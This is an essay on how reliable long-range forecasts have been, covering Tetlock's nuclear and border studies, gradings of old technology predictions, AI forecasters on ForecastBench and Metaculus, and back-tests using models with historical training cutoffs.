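
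But 65% of answers were zero, partly because forecasters had to choose multiples of 10% and round very small chances down. The calibration figures therefore mostly show that events given no chance rarely happened. Higher probabilities are a harder test. When nuclear experts gave a country a more than 50% chance of going nuclear, it did so in 51 of 66 cases (77%). When other specialists did, it went nuclear in 46 of 83 cases (55%). These forecasts were all at least 60%, so the other specialists were overconfident on them.

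Even this result rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so all 97 successes concern those three. The study's significance tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, although a country that hasn't tested a bomb within 25 years also hasn't tested one within the first five or ten. The experts' advantage is probably real, but much less certain than the reported p-value below 0.001 suggests.

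### Why slow change helps forecasters

Tetlock and his colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, where fewer than a quarter of cases would change in 25 years. About 12% of the countries on the nuclear list changed. Anyone who knew that figure could get a Brier score of 0.10 without knowing anything about the individual countries. A low Brier score therefore partly reflects easy questions, as Tetlock and his colleagues acknowledge about their own results.

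A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures discrimination by how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case that happened than to one that didn't. For 25-year nuclear forecasts, experts did this 97% of the time and generalists 89%. The paper attributes such high figures to a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

The scores here also depended on how the researchers judged outcomes. They had counted the border between China and India as unchanged. When they reversed that one verdict out of 40, the 25-year Brier score for borders rose from 0.15 to 0.17. Reversing the verdict on Ethiopia and Eritrea made almost no difference. Changing an outcome from no to yes adds 1 − 2p to the Brier score for a forecast of p, so a disputed verdict affects the score more the further the forecast was from 50%.

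A single catastrophe could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

### Grading old technology forecasts

Technology forecasts are more like forecasts of AI milestones, and there are thousands of old ones. Open Philanthropy tried to learn from them in 2019, with little success. Muehlhauser (2019) explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most forecasters never stated probabilities, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time had been 50% or 90% sure.

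Many forecasts are also too vague to grade. One from 1964 expected automation to progress by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that can only pass IQ tests would count, or one that beats people at chess. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, so whether the forecast was right depends on the grader. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, graders found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

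The consultancy Arb Research graded hundreds of predictions from the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Most of the predictions looked 30 years or more ahead. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concludes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Holden Karnofsky, who asked for the study, discusses it on his blog, Cold Takes.

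Karnofsky chose these writers because they were famous for their fiction, not their accuracy, which avoids the bias of remembering only the forecasters who were right. He finds it impressive that Asimov got half of his predictions right, because they were detailed and not obvious. He is much less impressed by Heinlein's successes, since several only ruled out things like time travel. His reading is reasonable, but it depends on his sense of what seemed obvious in 1964. Two other reviews of old forecasts found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, but we can't tell which forecasters did better without a measure of how difficult their predictions were.

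A reader disputed some of the Arb verdicts. Heinlein had predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar network. The graders first marked this correct, apparently because autopilots exist, then changed it to "ambiguous" when the reader objected. The reader replied that the prediction was simply wrong. They also couldn't agree on Heinlein's 1949 claim that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, cash on delivery. The grader took this to mean cheap commercial trips and marked it wrong, while the reader took it to mean that the technology would come once somebody paid for it.

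The readers who raised these disputes were looking for mistakes, so the disputes can't be used to estimate an error rate. But the grader accepted that most of the predictions were much less clear than modern forecasting questions. A hit rate of 50% could easily be 40% or 60% with different graders, and the record is almost no evidence about calibration.

### AI forecasters on short questions

AI systems are another possible source of evidence, because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply and researchers can repeat the test under different conditions. This only works if they forecast well, and by mid-2026 the best ones were close to the level of the best human forecasters.

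*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* details the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 claim. A system from Cassi AI came closest, and the institute could not distinguish its accuracy from that of superforecasters (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16, which leave a substantial possibility that superforecasters are more accurate than those systems.

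ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically from data series such as share prices, where a computer's ability to look up past rates is a large advantage. It takes the rest from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and on these questions Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time.

Good Judgment objects that an AI system can do well on market questions by copying the market. In an earlier round, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. This doesn't prove that the leading systems of 2026 do the same. The objection matters for AI milestones because a system forecasting AGI has no well-tested market price to copy.

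Metaculus runs a more direct comparison called FutureEval, in which AI systems and paid professional forecasters answer the same questions at the same time. In the round that began in January 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of ten professionals on 99 questions. The bots scored 1.25 points per question lower than the professionals, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points lower to 2.37 points higher. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had lost by 20 points.

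The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The gap has probably narrowed further since then, given the AI systems' results in the September Metaculus Cup.

All these questions cover short periods. The FutureEval questions resolved between January and May 2026, so none ran for more than about five months. ForecastBench adds a system to its main ranking 50 days after the system submits forecasts. A 25-year forecast runs about 60 times as long as the longest FutureEval question.

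### Asking a model about decades already past

Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal way to test long-term AI forecasts, which is to have an AI system with no knowledge of modern events forecast a period that is already over. In such a test, called a back-test, a researcher could train a model only on text from before 1931, ask it for thousands of probabilities about the following 50 years, and score them immediately. She could then compare questions about 1935 with questions about 1975 to measure how quickly calibration worsens as forecasts reach further ahead.

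The main danger is leakage, where information from after the cutoff reaches the model. Even a small leak can spoil the result. If a model would have a Brier score of 0.20 without leakage, but has learned the answers to a tenth of the questions and gets them exactly right, its score falls to 0.18. That gain is as large as the lead that ordinary specialists had over the average-rate rule on nuclear weapons after 25 years.

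The easiest approach is to tell a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a paper on detecting leaks, uses such instructions and also requires the model to give the date when each fact it cites first became public. This makes leaks easier to spot, but facts the model doesn't cite, such as how the Cold War ended, can still influence its answers, because it can't easily reason as if it had never learned them.

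Letting the model search the web creates more leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) filters out pages dated after the cutoff, but warns that somebody may have updated an older page without changing its date. Agencies also revise old economic figures, so today's value for 1990 may differ from the one people saw in 1990. More subtly, the ranking of search results can reveal what later turned out to matter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which only later became central to arguments about COVID-19.

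The questions can also leak information about outcomes. If researchers write them from later news reports, they will ask mostly about things that happened, because newspapers rarely report on events that didn't occur. Asking a model with a 1930 training cutoff about the chance of an atomic bomb by 1950 would give it a large hint. The safest questions would come from documents written before the cutoff, such as the predictions and worries of people at the time.

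Training a model from scratch on old text avoids the first problem, at least in principle. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built models trained only on text from before a fixed date, and describe the results as a conservative lower limit on how accurate forecasts can be. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model with a 1913 cutoff and reviews similar projects, including some whose training data accidentally contained later text. One model trained on London writing from 1800 to 1875 produced the words "Digitized by Google". Another, with a 1930 cutoff, correctly named the person who was US president in 1936.

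These models are also small. Those with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024 have at most 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than leading commercial models. If a small model forecast the 1950s badly, that might be because nobody can forecast 20 years ahead or because the model was weak. A good forecast would be more informative, provided that researchers could rule out leakage.

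One way to measure leakage is to compare a model's performance on questions that resolved before its training data ended with its performance on questions that resolved afterwards. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) does this, using crowd forecasts from the time to adjust for differences in difficulty. If the model does unusually well on the older questions, it has probably memorized some answers. This method works for recent years but not for 1930, because there are no crowd probability forecasts from then.

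No one seems to have published a scored back-test that runs over decades. The developers of talkie, a "vintage" model built partly to study forecasting, have claimed some predictive ability, but Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* says they gave no evidence that would let other researchers repeat the experiment. The Financial Times ran a shorter test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, with controls on what the AI system could know. According to Good Judgment, the system only matched the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices.

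### Carrying the results over to AI milestones

The argument for using these records is that good forecasters rely on habits that apply to any subject. They look for a base rate, adjust it for the case at hand and average their views with other people's. In Tetlock's data, averaging helped most with 25-year forecasts. The nuclear experts were ahead at both five and 25 years, so early accuracy was some guide to later accuracy.

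Some mistakes probably carry over to AI forecasts too. If an event has a 10% chance of happening within five years and the yearly risk stays constant, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who started at 10% or higher raised their forecasts for later dates by less than a constant yearly risk implies. Someone with the same habit could give a sensible probability for AGI by 2030 and still give one that is much too low for 2050.

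However, expecting slow change, the habit that helps most on slow-moving subjects, may make forecasts about AI worse, as it may have done in Steinhardt's contests. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-term questions but may be a bad one for long-term questions. Metaculus gives its own bots the same rule, instructing them to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

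AI forecasters seem to share this weakness with people. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute say that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help much, because it then raises its estimates for every AI question without working out what would follow.

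Base rates are also harder to find for AGI. Tetlock's forecasters could list the countries with nuclear weapons programmes and check how many earlier programmes had succeeded, but there are no earlier AGIs to count. The nuclear questions had a clear criterion, since a test explosion is hard to hide or dispute, while people still disagree about whether current AI systems already count as AGI.

It isn't clear whether AI is more like the nuclear half of Tetlock's study or the border-change half. He and his colleagues suggest that nuclear experts had an advantage because the engineering behind a bomb follows well-understood principles, unlike the causes of border changes. AI milestones depend partly on engineering, but also on investment, regulation and what companies decide to announce. The study therefore doesn't show whether AI researchers should be trusted more than generalists.

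A good record does not always help to choose between long-run views either. In 1997 the nuclear experts and the other specialists disagreed about the risk of nuclear war within ten years, but gave nearly the same answers for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%). Knowing that the experts had been more accurate would therefore have made little difference to a forecast for 2097. In the XPT the long-run views did differ, but they were almost unrelated to short-run accuracy.

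A back-test could at least measure how well models forecast fast trends. Researchers could ask a model with a 1930 cutoff about the speed of aircraft, or one with a 1960 cutoff about the price of computing, and compare its calibration there with its calibration on borders and governments. If the models consistently expected too little change in the fast-moving technologies, that would be a reason to distrust similarly conservative forecasts about AI. To find out how much vague wording matters, researchers could include predictions as vague as Heinlein's and have several people grade them separately.
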